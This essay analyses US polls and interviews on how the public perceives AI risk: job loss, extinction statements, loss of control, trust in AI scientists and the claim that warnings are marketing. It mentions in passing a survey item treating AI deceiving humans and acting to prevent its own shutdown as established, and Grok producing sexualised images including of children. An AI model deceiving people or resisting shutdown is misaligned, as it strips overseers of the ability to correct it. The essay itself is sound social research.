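People describe the threat to jobs in more personal terms than most other worries about AI. Slingshot Strategies told respondents that an AI executive had forecast the loss of half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, with unemployment of 10% to 20%, and asked how this made them feel about AI. In response, 48% expressed fear or firm opposition. Because the question supplied the forecast, this figure measures reactions to a warning about jobs, not how many people would have raised the subject themselves. But people also raised it in answer to broader questions. A 39-year-old musician from California disliked AI because companies use artists' past work without paying, and because it takes jobs while "funneling the money upward".

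Some people see job loss itself as the catastrophe. A 79-year-old woman from Michigan told Slingshot that robots do not buy consumer goods, so mass unemployment would make the whole economy collapse. If a speaker told her that AI could bring down civilisation, she might well agree but have that economic collapse in mind. Others fear employers. "AI doesn't scare me", one person wrote to Civiqs, but "Capitalists who want to replace workers with it do scare me". To that person, a warning about an AI that no longer obeys its owners may seem to miss the point, since the trouble comes from what the owners want.

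### Why some people rejected the extinction statement

The most detailed answers to an actual warning come from 2023. Rethink Priorities had estimated that 59% of US adults agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement and 26% disagreed. It then recruited 1,101 new participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and asked whether they agreed and why. It sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed into categories, and one explanation could fall into several.

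| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36.0% | "It's not nuclear war bad" |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | "The risk of extinction from A.I. is overblown" |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | "It is unlikely to happen anytime soon" |
| Humans will stay in control | 8.8% | "AI will always rely on humans" |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | "I think AI technology should be embraced" |
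| AI lacks the necessary mind or autonomy | 5.0% | "I don't think that AI can have consciousness" |
| The idea comes from science fiction | 2.9% | "these people watch a little too many sci fi movies" |
| AI has no body | 0.6% | An AI could not make us extinct "without a physical body" |

The most common objection partly reflects the statement's wording, which puts AI "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war. Many people took this to mean that the three are equally serious. Others brought up climate change, which the statement leaves out. A person could reject the comparison and still want governments to reduce the risk from AI. Younger participants put other problems first more often than older ones (43% against 28%, split at the median age of 30), but Rethink Priorities found this in an exploratory analysis and recommended checking it in a larger sample.

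Copied art and lost jobs are not among the main reasons people gave. This is only weak evidence against the idea that such grievances lead people to reject warnings, because people may not know why they reject a claim. Rethink Priorities cautioned that respondents may have made up reasons after reaching a verdict. Someone who disliked the signatories because of a dispute over art could have written "other priorities" because it sounds more respectable, and answering that objection would not change their mind.

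Many participants thought "not yet" was a sufficient answer to a warning. They did not say why a danger that is years away needs no attention now, although they may have assumed that it would develop slowly or that governments would have time to react. One participant had heard such warnings before and had written a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, "and here we are 39 years later". Past false alarms are a reasonable ground for doubt, but a weaker one if AI has changed a lot since those predictions.

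Few people name AI unprompted when asked what could cause human extinction. Rethink Priorities describes a survey in which the Existential Risk Observatory asked people for the three most likely causes of human extinction by 2100, without giving them a list. About 7% of American respondents and 11% of Dutch respondents included AI. People can agree with a statement linking AI to extinction even if the link would not have occurred to them.

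### Who loses control, and to whom

Specialists who write about "loss of control" usually mean that people can no longer constrain what an AI does. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that much of this work never defines control, and argues that humans could lose it through the disruption AI causes, without any AI gaining it. If specialists leave the term undefined, lay listeners will probably supply their own meaning.

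Civiqs's respondents used the word "control" in two ways. About 12% complained mainly about a lack of control and regulation, by which they meant oversight. They said companies were "moving too fast to chase profit", or that nobody was checking the people who wrote the software. Another 8% feared an AI that acts on its own, and one wrote of "a super-intelligence that we will soon be unable to control". Both groups could agree that "we are losing control of AI", but the first wants a regulator to supervise companies, while the second fears that supervision will fail.

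Reddit users' fears about control range just as widely. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) groups two different kinds under autonomy and sense of control. One user was "genuinely terrified" after following experts' discussion of AI risk and panicked about dying young. Another asked whether embarrassing chats ever disappear from a company's records.

Some people fear both that AI will escape human control and that the people who run AI companies will have too much power. In April 2026 the polling firm YouGov had an AI program interview 1,184 US adults, who had agreed to chat with it, about what they would tell the leaders of the biggest AI companies. The program asked up to 12 questions and adapted them to each person's replies. A woman over 55 said that AI was already writing its own code, then added that she did not want "the likes of Elon Musk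 and Altman" determining how her government should act. YouGov quoted her to illustrate the theme of regulation and power, but her words fit the theme of AI escaping human control almost as well.

One in five of YouGov's interviews touched on what the firm calls long-term existential risk. That theme covers AI escaping control, AI as a weapon, and changes in who holds power. YouGov illustrates it with a man who expected AI to change society more than the Industrial Revolution, nuclear power and the internet combined, which is not necessarily a prediction of disaster. The figure therefore does not show that a fifth of the participants feared extinction. The participants were also not typical of the country, since people who strongly dislike AI are unlikely to volunteer for a conversation with an AI.

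The clearest dispute about reinterpretation comes from an election campaign. In spring 2026, a volunteer canvassed about five shifts for Alex Bores, a candidate in a Democratic primary in New York, and reported online that voters had become surprisingly open to talking about existential risk from AI. The volunteer told them that people could lose control of the technology and that the companies developing it did not know how it works. About 90% of the voters who stopped stayed for the full conversation. The volunteer had canvassed for about 160 hours since 2020 and had never seen an issue hold people's attention so well.

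A commenter on the report thought the canvasser had misread the voters. The commenter argued that most hostility to AI concerns its use by large companies, governments and employers, and that "loss of control" means to ordinary people that they have no control over any of these. Most people, in the commenter's view, would find the idea of an AI taking over the world so strange that they would think of it only in connection with a film. The commenter compared the canvasser to UFO enthusiasts who hear that astronomers are worried about "the UFO problem" and conclude that astronomers believe in alien spaceships, when the astronomers are worried that other people keep believing in them.

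The canvasser replied that nobody had asked voters to fear extinction more than unemployment, and that worry about "not controlling" AI was already unusual. In 2025 the canvasser would have expected voters to call AI a word predictor or a financial bubble. As for the UFOs, the canvasser argued that political allies don't need to agree about aliens if they all want better telescopes. But the canvasser thought a campaign to stop AI development altogether would split the alliance, because a full stop would now cause a recession, and people who fear for their jobs would then want something different from people who fear extinction.

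This reply is a better defence of the alliance than an answer to the commenter. A voter could keep talking, or share the canvasser's alarm, with either meaning of control in mind. The canvasser was also trying to win votes, in a district where many people have degrees, and relied on personal judgement to decide which conversations were persuasive. Another commenter, whose experience differed from the first's, found that people mainly asked whether AI would take their job and whether it would take over the world. They took the question about jobs more seriously, but they were thinking about a takeover too.

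Better evidence on this point comes from 101 face-to-face interviews in New York and New Jersey. The interviewer found about half the participants by ringing doorbells and the rest in parks and streets. Around ten interviews were in Spanish. Participants heard that some companies are trying to build superhuman AI, "far smarter than any human at nearly everything". That definition makes it harder to mistake a question about control for one about employers. Almost everyone still worried that such an AI could become too powerful for humans to control. Of the 96 who gave an opinion on its development, only two wanted companies to build it under current rules or as fast as possible. The others wanted stricter regulation or no superhuman AI at all.

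These answers suggest that most people can understand the fear of an uncontrollable machine when someone describes it plainly, but they do not show that people expect such a machine. The interviewer had the impression that many of those excited about AI did not think superhuman AI was possible, but disliked the idea once they had to imagine it. A few refused to answer a question about something they considered impossible.

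Even in these interviews, the wording of a question led some people to misunderstand it. The interviewer asked whether people would be more likely to vote for a politician who supported limits on developing more powerful AI. Some who said they hated AI answered "much less likely", apparently because they had caught only the words "more powerful AI". When the interviewer said "controls" instead of "limits", at least one person thought the politician wanted to gain control of the AI. A telephone or online poll would have recorded both misunderstandings as sincere opinions.

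The interviewer was worried about AI and admitted that this could have influenced the results. When people rambled, the interviewer chose the closest option for them or offered the two or three that seemed to fit. The interviewer sometimes explained the question further when an answer seemed inconsistent, and might have been quicker to do so when the answer was unwelcome.

### Science fiction

Films give many people their only picture of how an AI could harm humanity. Civiqs named one of its themes the "Terminator scenario" because so many respondents mentioned that film, Skynet or similar stories. One respondent said that AI was already trying to remove the limits people put on it, then wrote, "Terminator did not end well for the humans". A 62-year-old woman from Florida told Slingshot that she opposed AI in war because in Hollywood films "it never ends well".

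Other people use the same films to dismiss the danger. Some who rejected the 2023 statement thought that its supporters had watched too many of them, or that being a popular subject for stories does not make something likely to happen. But only 2.9% of the 342, about ten people, gave this reason. Rethink Priorities did not analyse the answers of those who agreed with the statement, so its study cannot show whether films persuaded more people than they put off.

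Fiction may weaken a warning by leading people to expect a kind of AI that the warning doesn't describe. The machines in films like The Terminator have bodies and feelings, and they usually hate people. Two participants doubted that an AI could cause extinction without a physical presence, and another saw no reason for it to take over if it had no emotions. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires none of these traits, so listeners who picture the Terminator may reject it because of assumptions it doesn't rely on.

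One commenter on the canvassing report had a reply ready for voters who mentioned Skynet. The commenter would tell them that the story used to be fiction because nobody would hand weapons to a program they did not understand, and that people are now doing things of that kind. This reply uses the film to explain the danger, and the voter has to accept only that nobody fully understands the technology. The commenter did not report how well it worked.

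### Testing the warning against a chatbot

Many people also judge a warning by the AI they have used themselves. One person who rejected the 2023 statement wrote, "I can't even get Siri to reliable dictate my text messages", and concluded that the danger was not close. Another thought AI was "just taking information and rewriting it", which is similar to what artists say about image generators. For someone who believes this, the objection that AI copies art is also a reason to doubt that it could ever surpass people.

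Judging a warning by the AI people already know is sensible if future systems will resemble current ones. It works badly for claims about systems that do not exist yet, and it goes out of date. An objection based on what Siri could do in 2023 has little bearing on the AI of 2026. In 2025, Civiqs found that false or misleading output was still the most common reason people gave for calling AI unsafe, ahead of malicious use. People who think AI is dangerous because it is so often wrong may find it hard to believe in a danger that comes from AI being too capable.

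People can take AI's errors as a reason to worry less or to worry more. In 2023, one participant thought that AI would probably never be in a position to cause extinction because it makes things up. In 2026, several of Slingshot's respondents cited the bombing of a girls' school as evidence that AI was already failing at choosing military targets. They also saw AI as unreliable, but they were thinking of machines that people had given power despite their faults. Respondents leaned against the use of AI in war when Slingshot asked about it in general. But when Slingshot told them that the US military had used AI to process data and identify over 2,000 targets in Iran, the largest group supported that use, and many distinguished between an AI that analyses and one that decides.

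People do not always think of an AI beyond control when ordinary products show failures of control. In 2023, one participant argued that companies can clearly control what their AI does, because most manage to filter out illegal and sexual content. Slingshot later asked about an incident in which Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, created and shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women and more than 23,000 of children. The largest group of respondents, 34%, expressed outrage and disgust. Many blamed Musk personally for behaving badly, rather than taking the incident as evidence that companies cannot control their systems.

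It is unclear whether people become less worried as they use AI more. In Civiqs's survey, 72% of those who used AI every day in their personal lives said it was a good thing, compared with 22% of those who never used it. The New York interviewer had the impression, not based on a count, that the people who used AI most and knew most about it were more concerned. Both could be true, because a person can value today's chatbots and fear what comes after them. A 52-year-old man from Ohio, who was using AI more and more at work and enjoyed it, told Slingshot that it was "scary and intriguing at the same time" and could be very dangerous "in the wrong hands".

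## What polls show about everyday worries and belief in catastrophe

Interviews can show what people mean by a worry, but measuring how many people share it requires a representative survey. Surveys give fairly consistent figures for everyday worries about AI, but their figures for catastrophe range from 16% to more than 80%, largely because pollsters ask different questions.

### Jobs, bias, creative work and children

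Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 US adults on 19–23 March 2026, 70% thought AI was likely to mean fewer job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 79% expected fewer US jobs within ten years. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults between 16 June and 19 July 2026, asked instead whether AI's impact on "employment and jobs" over the next ten years would be positive or negative. A smaller share, 58%, said negative, and 23% chose a middle answer.

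Fewer people worry about their own job. Quinnipiac found that 30% of employed adults were concerned that AI might make their job obsolete. Annenberg reported that 29% of adults worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI, but 30% of its sample was not working. Among those who were working, the share was about 41%.

The number is higher when the question includes relatives. Blue Rose Research, a political research firm, surveyed 6,594 people on 11 March 2026 for *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*. 56% were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job within a year because of AI, but only 52% were concerned that this would happen for any reason, even though that includes AI. Mentioning AI seems to have prompted some of the concern, so answers about everyday worries aren't careful estimates either.

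YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,112 US citizens on 27–30 June 2025 and found that 57% had little or no trust in AI to make unbiased decisions. Some of them may have meant political slant rather than discrimination, as did many of the people who complained of bias to Civiqs.

None of these polls includes a question about copying creative work; the closest questions are about AI's effect on the arts. Annenberg found in February and March 2026 that 43% of adults expected a negative impact on "the creative arts" and 22% a positive one. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) surveyed 1,128 citizens on 14–16 August 2025 and found that 42% thought AI had already had a negative effect on creative culture and 32% a positive one. Someone might answer "negative" because artists are losing work or because the output is dull, without caring whether artists gave permission for their work to be copied.

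Worry about children is at least as common as worry about jobs. Annenberg found that 61% expected AI to have a negative impact on children's safety online. In the five-country survey of June 2025 that Trippenbach and colleagues analyse, 60% of people were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Among parents, 52% were worried about a child forming a friendship with an AI, and 69% about a romantic relationship. Seismic Foundation, which ran the survey, puts the figure for romance at 67% in its press release *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) and says the 57% were concerned about "mass unemployment".

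Job loss also comes first when people describe their fears in their own words. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) collected answers from 330 people representative of the US population. Reduced employment came up 144 times, misinformation 55 times, AI becoming uncontrollable 49 times and bias 26 times. Neither copied art nor extinction was a separate theme. Harvard students gave a similar ranking when the *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024) asked for their biggest concerns: 44 answers were about job loss, nine about extinction and three about bias. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) also found much more concern about immediate harms than about existential ones.

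### Likely, concerning or a priority

The US magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, and 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026).

YouGov gets higher figures by asking about concern. In 2023 it asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. In June 2025 the figure was 43%, with 16% very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. Because the question asks about a possibility, people can be concerned without thinking extinction is likely, just as they can agree with the 2023 statement without thinking so.

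People seem to separate how likely a disaster is from how bad it would be, and their concern can reflect either judgment. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), US registered voters rated the likelihood and severity of 18 scenarios. They thought existential risks, such as the collapse of civilisation, were much less likely than economic or ethical ones, but much more serious.

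The gap between The Argument's 27% and YouGov's 43% may not be due to wording alone, because the polls were a year apart and one sampled only voters. Two of YouGov's own surveys make a better comparison. Seven weeks after the June survey, YouGov showed a similar sample a list of dangers and asked them to choose up to three that were most likely to cause human extinction. Only 16% chose "robots / artificial intelligence", while 55% chose nuclear war and 34% climate change. Many people could worry about AI and still use their three choices on dangers they know better.

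The highest figures come from questions about control. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, put a two-sentence statement to 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June 2026 (*AI Toplines*, 2026). The first sentence warned of "a serious risk of losing control of these systems" as they become more powerful, and the second called on Congress to address the risk. Some 84% agreed and 7% disagreed. But people who simply wanted Congress to do more about AI could not accept the second sentence without the first. People also tend to agree with statements that an interviewer reads to them, whatever the content.

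The table sets five of these questions side by side, in shortened form.

| Question | Poll | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which dangers, up to three, are most likely to cause human extinction? | YouGov, August 2025, 1,128 US citizens | 16% picked AI |
| Is it likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI? | The Argument, May–June 2026, 3,008 registered voters | 27% said likely |
| How concerned are you that AI will end the human race? | YouGov, June 2025, 1,112 US citizens | 43% very or somewhat concerned |
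| Should reducing the risk of extinction from AI be a global priority? | Rethink Priorities, June 2023, 2,407 US adults | 59% agreed |
| Is there a serious risk of losing control of AI, and should Congress address it? | AIPI, June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | 84% agreed |

Poll results depend on the answers offered as well as the question. In Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* (2025), a survey of 1,509 adults between 30 July and 4 August 2025, 85% were concerned about "loss of human oversight in AI use". Respondents could choose between three degrees of concern but only one answer for no concern. Without the 27% who were "somewhat" concerned, the figure falls to 58%. The phrase could also cover anything from a hospital that lets software make decisions without a doctor to a machine that nobody can stop.

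Conditions in a question have a similar effect. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that called for a pause in AI development in 2023, reported that half of Americans think it very likely that advanced AI will significantly harm humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". Someone who expects good safeguards can agree and still feel safe. Respondents might also count mass unemployment as significant harm.

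Some of the concern about extinction may not be about AI. In another YouGov survey, 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, almost the same share as for AI. The question didn't say which technology, so respondents may have been thinking of AI, or many may have a general unease about technology that they express whenever a pollster asks.

### Why believers rarely put AI first

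In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% placed AI among their two most important issues. Voters who thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two made up 25% of the total, so about 2% did both. That means roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely put AI in their top two, compared with about 5% of everyone else. Because of rounding, the 7% could be anything from 4% to 11%, but even at 11%, the great majority of people who thought extinction likely ranked at least two other issues above AI.

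The poll's headline says these voters "don't care", but it may instead be that many never held the belief very firmly. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,770 US adults on 23–27 October 2025. Android Central (2025) reported the results under a headline that most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day, but also reported that 61% thought it likely that AI would "never surpass human intelligence". If both majorities were reported correctly, some people must have given both answers. The two answers are compatible, since an AI less intelligent than people could still do enormous damage if it controlled nuclear weapons. But these respondents cannot have had in mind the danger that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, which depends on an AI more intelligent than people.

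Opinions about AI are also only moderately stable. Annenberg interviewed mostly the same people in both of its 2026 surveys, about four months apart, and asked each time whether AI's impact on the country would be positive or negative. The correlation between the two sets of answers was 0.64, where 1 would mean everyone kept the same relative position. Some people may have changed their minds for good reasons, but others probably had no settled view. A question about extinction, which most people have thought about less, may well get less stable answers.

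Helplessness could also explain the gap, because people have little reason to name a danger as a political issue if they think nobody can prevent it. Trippenbach and colleagues write that people in the Seismic research saw AI as something that happens to them. But 82% of AIPI's respondents agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they show they can control it, so most people can recognise a possible remedy. They might still doubt that Congress would impose it. A pollster could test this by asking people who think extinction likely whether anything can be done about it, then comparing the answers of those who rank AI highly as a political issue with the answers of those who do not.

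Lakshya Jain, who runs The Argument's polling, and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs think the most likely explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until voters see AI affecting their own lives. They note, for example, that voters oppose banning automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. Jain compares this to the Supreme Court's decision to end the national right to abortion, which was unpopular in polls beforehand but hurt Republicans badly only after it happened.

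People also seem to see AI as a greater risk to society than to themselves. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 2,519 US adults, in which 48.6% rated AI in the top two categories of risk for society, but only 24.1% did so for themselves. Human extinction within their lifetimes would kill them too, so people who rate the risk to society higher must be thinking mainly of other harms, or of an extinction after their own death.

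The simplest explanation is that people have more pressing problems. Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 2,000 Registered Voters* (2026) asked voters on 15–18 June to name, in their own words, the most important political issue "right now". The economy came first with 34%, and AI did not get its own category. Blue Rose Research found that 61% of Americans thought their life had become less affordable over the previous year. It ranked AI 29th of 39 issues, though AI had gained more importance in a year than any other issue.

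Results differ when polls ask about the next few years. GZERO Media (2026) reported a survey by the research firm Public First of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, in which just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. Similarly, 74% of AIPI's respondents expected AI to become a more important political issue. These answers are easier to explain if people see AI as distant and have more pressing needs than if they are indifferent to it. They are also slight evidence that people don't feel helpless, since those who had given up on the problem would have less reason to expect it to matter more in politics.

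### Are people with grievances more likely to believe in catastrophe?

None of these polls directly shows whether people with a given grievance are more likely to believe in an AI catastrophe. That would require a table showing how many people with the grievance hold that belief and how many people without it do. The polls report that 70% of Americans expect fewer jobs and 27% of voters think extinction likely, but these figures don't show whether the 27% come mostly from the 70%.

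The Seismic survey was large enough for such an analysis, but Trippenbach and colleagues do not report one. Instead, they used an algorithm to sort respondents into 20 groups with similar answers on 15 topics. For each topic, respondents placed themselves between two opposed statements. The paper describes two groups in detail. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" use AI a lot and are unusually worried about their jobs. "World Guardians" feel their own jobs are fairly safe but worry more than most about AI's effects on society, and 57% of them worry about AI making decisions in war.

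These groups suggest that a person can worry about large dangers from AI without a personal grievance about work. In focus groups, the Urbanites connected their fears about jobs to a wider loss of control. But the remarks Trippenbach and colleagues quote are about capitalism, rich people and "tech bros", which looks more like reinterpretation than belief in an uncontrollable machine. The researchers also chose to describe these groups partly because their members were more concerned about AI and more likely to take political action, so the pattern may not hold for everyone else.

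Blue Rose Research goes further and concludes that voters see AI and the cost of living as "one unified threat". Its slides show that 64% of Americans think the country is rigged for the elite, 69% think AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful, and 79% worry that the government has no plan for job losses. These questions came from separate surveys in December 2025, January 2026 and March 2026, so the percentages don't show whether the same people hold these views. Even in a single survey, views this common would overlap a great deal by chance. If belief in a rigged system were unrelated to fear of superhuman AI, 44% of people would still hold both views (0.64 × 0.69).

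*Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) asked Americans about eight worrying uses of AI, including a threat to their job, an AI robot recommending their cancer treatment and scam phone calls. The answers were consistent enough to combine into one scale. Its alpha, a measure of how closely answers go together, was 0.87, which implies an average correlation of about 0.46 between any two of the eight questions. People who worry about one use of AI therefore tend to worry about others, but this doesn't establish whether they also tend to worry about extinction.

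*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* did include existential risks, and it found four groups of scenarios whose severity ratings had correlations above 0.5. But someone can rate both unemployment and extinction as terrible without expecting either. Even if likelihood ratings were correlated, they would only measure people's forecasts, and someone can forecast unemployment without having a grievance about it.

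Comparisons by age and party give conflicting hints about whether worry about jobs goes with belief in catastrophe. Annenberg found that 69% of adults under 30 expected AI to harm employment, compared with 50% of those aged 65 or over. The younger group was also more likely to pick AI as a cause of extinction in YouGov's August survey (21% against 11%). Democrats, however, were more pessimistic than Republicans about jobs (66% against 50%) but less likely to pick AI as a cause of extinction (12% against 18%).

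The format of YouGov's question may explain the reversal, since 56% of Democrats used one of their three choices on climate change, compared with only 12% of Republicans. When YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, with no list to choose from, Democrats were more concerned than Republicans, by 46% to 37%. These results don't show that the same individuals hold both views, because young people as a group could be gloomier about jobs and about extinction even if different young people held each worry.

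The two worries have also moved in opposite directions. YouGov found that the share of workers who expected AI to reduce jobs in their industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025. Concern about extinction rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June. The periods overlap only partly, but these trends would be surprising if fear of extinction simply followed fear for jobs.

If a poll found that people with a grievance were more likely to believe in catastrophe, anger about jobs or art might be making the warning more believable, or a general distrust might be producing both the grievance and the belief. Consider a hypothetical population in which half the people distrust institutions. Among them, 80% worry about jobs and 40% believe in catastrophe. Among the rest, 40% worry about jobs and 10% believe in catastrophe. Within each half, worry about jobs is unrelated to belief in catastrophe.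 Across the whole population, however, 30% of those who worry about jobs believe in catastrophe, compared with 17.5% of those who do not. Someone reporting this poll could easily and wrongly conclude that fear for jobs nearly doubles belief in catastrophe.

Researchers could measure distrust and compare people who have the same amount of it, but other explanations would remain. People who think AI is very capable have more reason to expect both lost jobs and lost control than people who think it produces rubbish. Belief in catastrophe could also cause worry about jobs, because anyone who accepts that AI will out-think humanity will probably expect it to do their work. A positive correlation would not rule out a discrediting effect either, because distrust could raise belief in catastrophe by more than dislike of the speakers lowers it.

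Interviewing the same people more than once would let researchers see whether those who lose work to AI later become more likely to believe in catastrophe. In 2026, 1,241 people answered both of Annenberg's surveys, but neither survey asked about extinction. Answers that change randomly from one survey to the next would also make any real connection look weaker than it is. If answers to both questions changed as much as those about AI's impact on the country, and all the change was random, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.32.

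## Whom people trust to warn them, and the suspicion of marketing

Many of the people who warn about advanced AI also build it, and surveys find that Americans have little trust in them. But distrust doesn't always make a warning less credible. Someone who thinks a car maker is careless will doubt its assurance that a car is safe, but will probably believe the company when it recalls the car for bad brakes. Most surveys ask whether people generally trust AI companies or scientists, and few ask whether people believe their warnings.

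### AI scientists compared with other scientists

Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, compared Americans' views of AI scientists with their views of climate scientists and of scientists in general. Their scale has 13 items, which they group into five factors:

- credibility, which covers whether the scientists are competent and trustworthy and share the respondent's values
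- prudence, which includes whether their work causes unintended consequences
- unbiasedness, including whether they can overcome their biases
- self-correction, meaning that they catch mistakes, take responsibility for them and prevent fraud
- benefit, both to the country and to the respondent

In February 2025, 1,716 adults rated AI scientists and scientists in general. The ratings of climate scientists come from a November 2023 survey of 1,538 adults. The table gives the average scores for seven of the items on a scale from 1 to 5, where higher is more favourable.

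| Item | AI scientists | Scientists in general | Climate scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Avoid cutting corners | 2.80 | 2.91 | 3.12 |
| Benefit the country | 3.37 | 3.87 | 3.50 |
| Catch mistakes | 3.22 | 3.37 | 3.22 |

AI scientists had the worst overall rating of the three groups, and their lowest score was for unintended consequences. Walter and colleagues conclude that this item accounts for the difference between the groups. That seems only partly right, because AI scientists trailed scientists in general by slightly more on trustworthiness (0.59) than on unintended consequences (0.52). They trailed by only 0.26 on competence, so people seem to doubt AI scientists' ability less than their intentions and care. Still, their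 trustworthiness score of 2.97 is almost exactly the middle of the scale, so the average respondent was neutral rather than hostile.

In the October 2025 survey by Eom and colleagues, 69.5% of respondents agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones, so at least a fifth expected both.

People who believe that AI scientists cause unintended harm could find their warnings more credible, because they already accept a milder version of the claim that developers could lose control of what they build. Low trust in AI scientists could make those warnings less credible, but trust matters most when an expert tells people not to worry. An AI scientist who admits that the field may lose control of its work is speaking against the field's interest, which should make the admission more persuasive, according to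 the theory of biased speakers.

Walter and colleagues did not ask about warnings, so their results are consistent with either effect. Respondents also had to decide for themselves who counts as an AI scientist, so some may have pictured an engineer at OpenAI and others a university professor such as Bengio, who signed the 2023 extinction statement.

Liberals and conservatives differ much less in their ratings of AI scientists than in their ratings of climate scientists or scientists in general. On the five-point scale, liberals rated climate scientists 1.32 points higher than conservatives did, and scientists in general 0.85 points higher. For AI scientists, the difference was 0.48 in 2024 and 0.28 in 2025. A listener's politics therefore gave little reason to expect them to dismiss an AI scientist's warning the way many conservatives dismiss those of climate scientists. Dror Walter said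 in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* that AI had not become a partisan issue, "at least not yet".

### Whom people would trust for guidance

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey asked 2,000 US adults whom they would trust most for guidance on AI safety. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the report on the survey by the research firm Bryson Gillette, found that people most trusted university AI researchers, followed by international bodies, AI researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) puts the combined share for AI researchers and international bodies at 69%, and reports that people trusted AI companies and their leaders much less.

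About one in five respondents trusted nobody, and the share was 30% among people who were very concerned about AI's long-term impact. The people most worried about AI are therefore harder than average for any messenger to reach, even one who agrees with them. Some may be worried because they think nobody involved is honest. The share was also high among people who had never used AI (35%), so others may have answered this way because the subject does not interest them.

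Bryson Gillette also sorted respondents by their scores on a test of what AI can already do. The lowest-scoring group trusted company executives and engineers about as much as university researchers. The test counted it as correct that AI can already deceive humans and act to prevent its own shutdown. Anyone who had accepted the warnings would get these questions right, so the score partly measures agreement with the warnings, and the result doesn't by itself show that people stop trusting companies as they learn more.

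Other surveys also find low trust in the companies, although each measures a different kind of trust. Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest share for any institution listed. The figure was 20% for both the federal government and international bodies, and 43% for independent experts. An AI company has little reason to understate public trust in AI companies, so the result is fairly believable. In the Seismic Foundation's five-country survey, 42% doubted that AI developers have the public's interests in mind, and 33% accepted that they do. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of earlier surveys, also found low to middling trust in technology companies, and often in governments too.

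A person can think that a company should not decide how AI develops and still take its warnings seriously. A Quinnipiac University poll published on 30 September 2026 found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. At least 47% of Americans must therefore have held both views (74 + 73 − 100), which means that more than 60% of those who distrusted the leaders were still concerned about the danger those leaders describe.

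The overlap doesn't show that the leaders persuaded anyone. People could have heard about the danger from others, or could see the leaders as the danger. When Quinnipiac asked respondents which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Someone in the larger group may fear for human survival because of what they think of company heads. That person would be reinterpreting the warning about an uncontrollable machine rather than accepting it.

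### The charge that warnings are marketing

Critics of AI companies say one reason to distrust their warnings is that claiming a product could end humanity also advertises how powerful it is. Michael Serazio, who studies media and advertising at Boston College, makes a version of this argument in a Fortune commentary (Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*). He writes that a technology able to wipe out civilisation can "surely handle some work emails".

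The argument is stronger for investors than for office workers. AI is extremely expensive to develop, and its profits are still uncertain. OpenAI and Anthropic both hope to sell shares to the public at valuations of around a trillion dollars. Those valuations only make sense if buyers expect AI to transform the economy, and a warning of extinction implies that it will. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* says such warnings also suggest that only a few companies can build AI safely, and calls this an effective message for fundraising. In February 2026 Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion.

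Regulation could extend the advantage of established companies. If governments accept that AI is extremely dangerous, they may require safety tests, licences and legal work that a large company can afford but a start-up cannot. The established companies would then face less competition, and could present the rules as proof that they are responsible.

Serazio accepts that the risks can be real, and argues that a warning can be "*both* alarmist and advertising", whether or not the speaker intends it. This makes his argument hard to refute, because showing that Amodei sincerely fears AI would not count against it. But if a warning can be both true and good for business, its value as marketing does not give listeners a reason to think it false.

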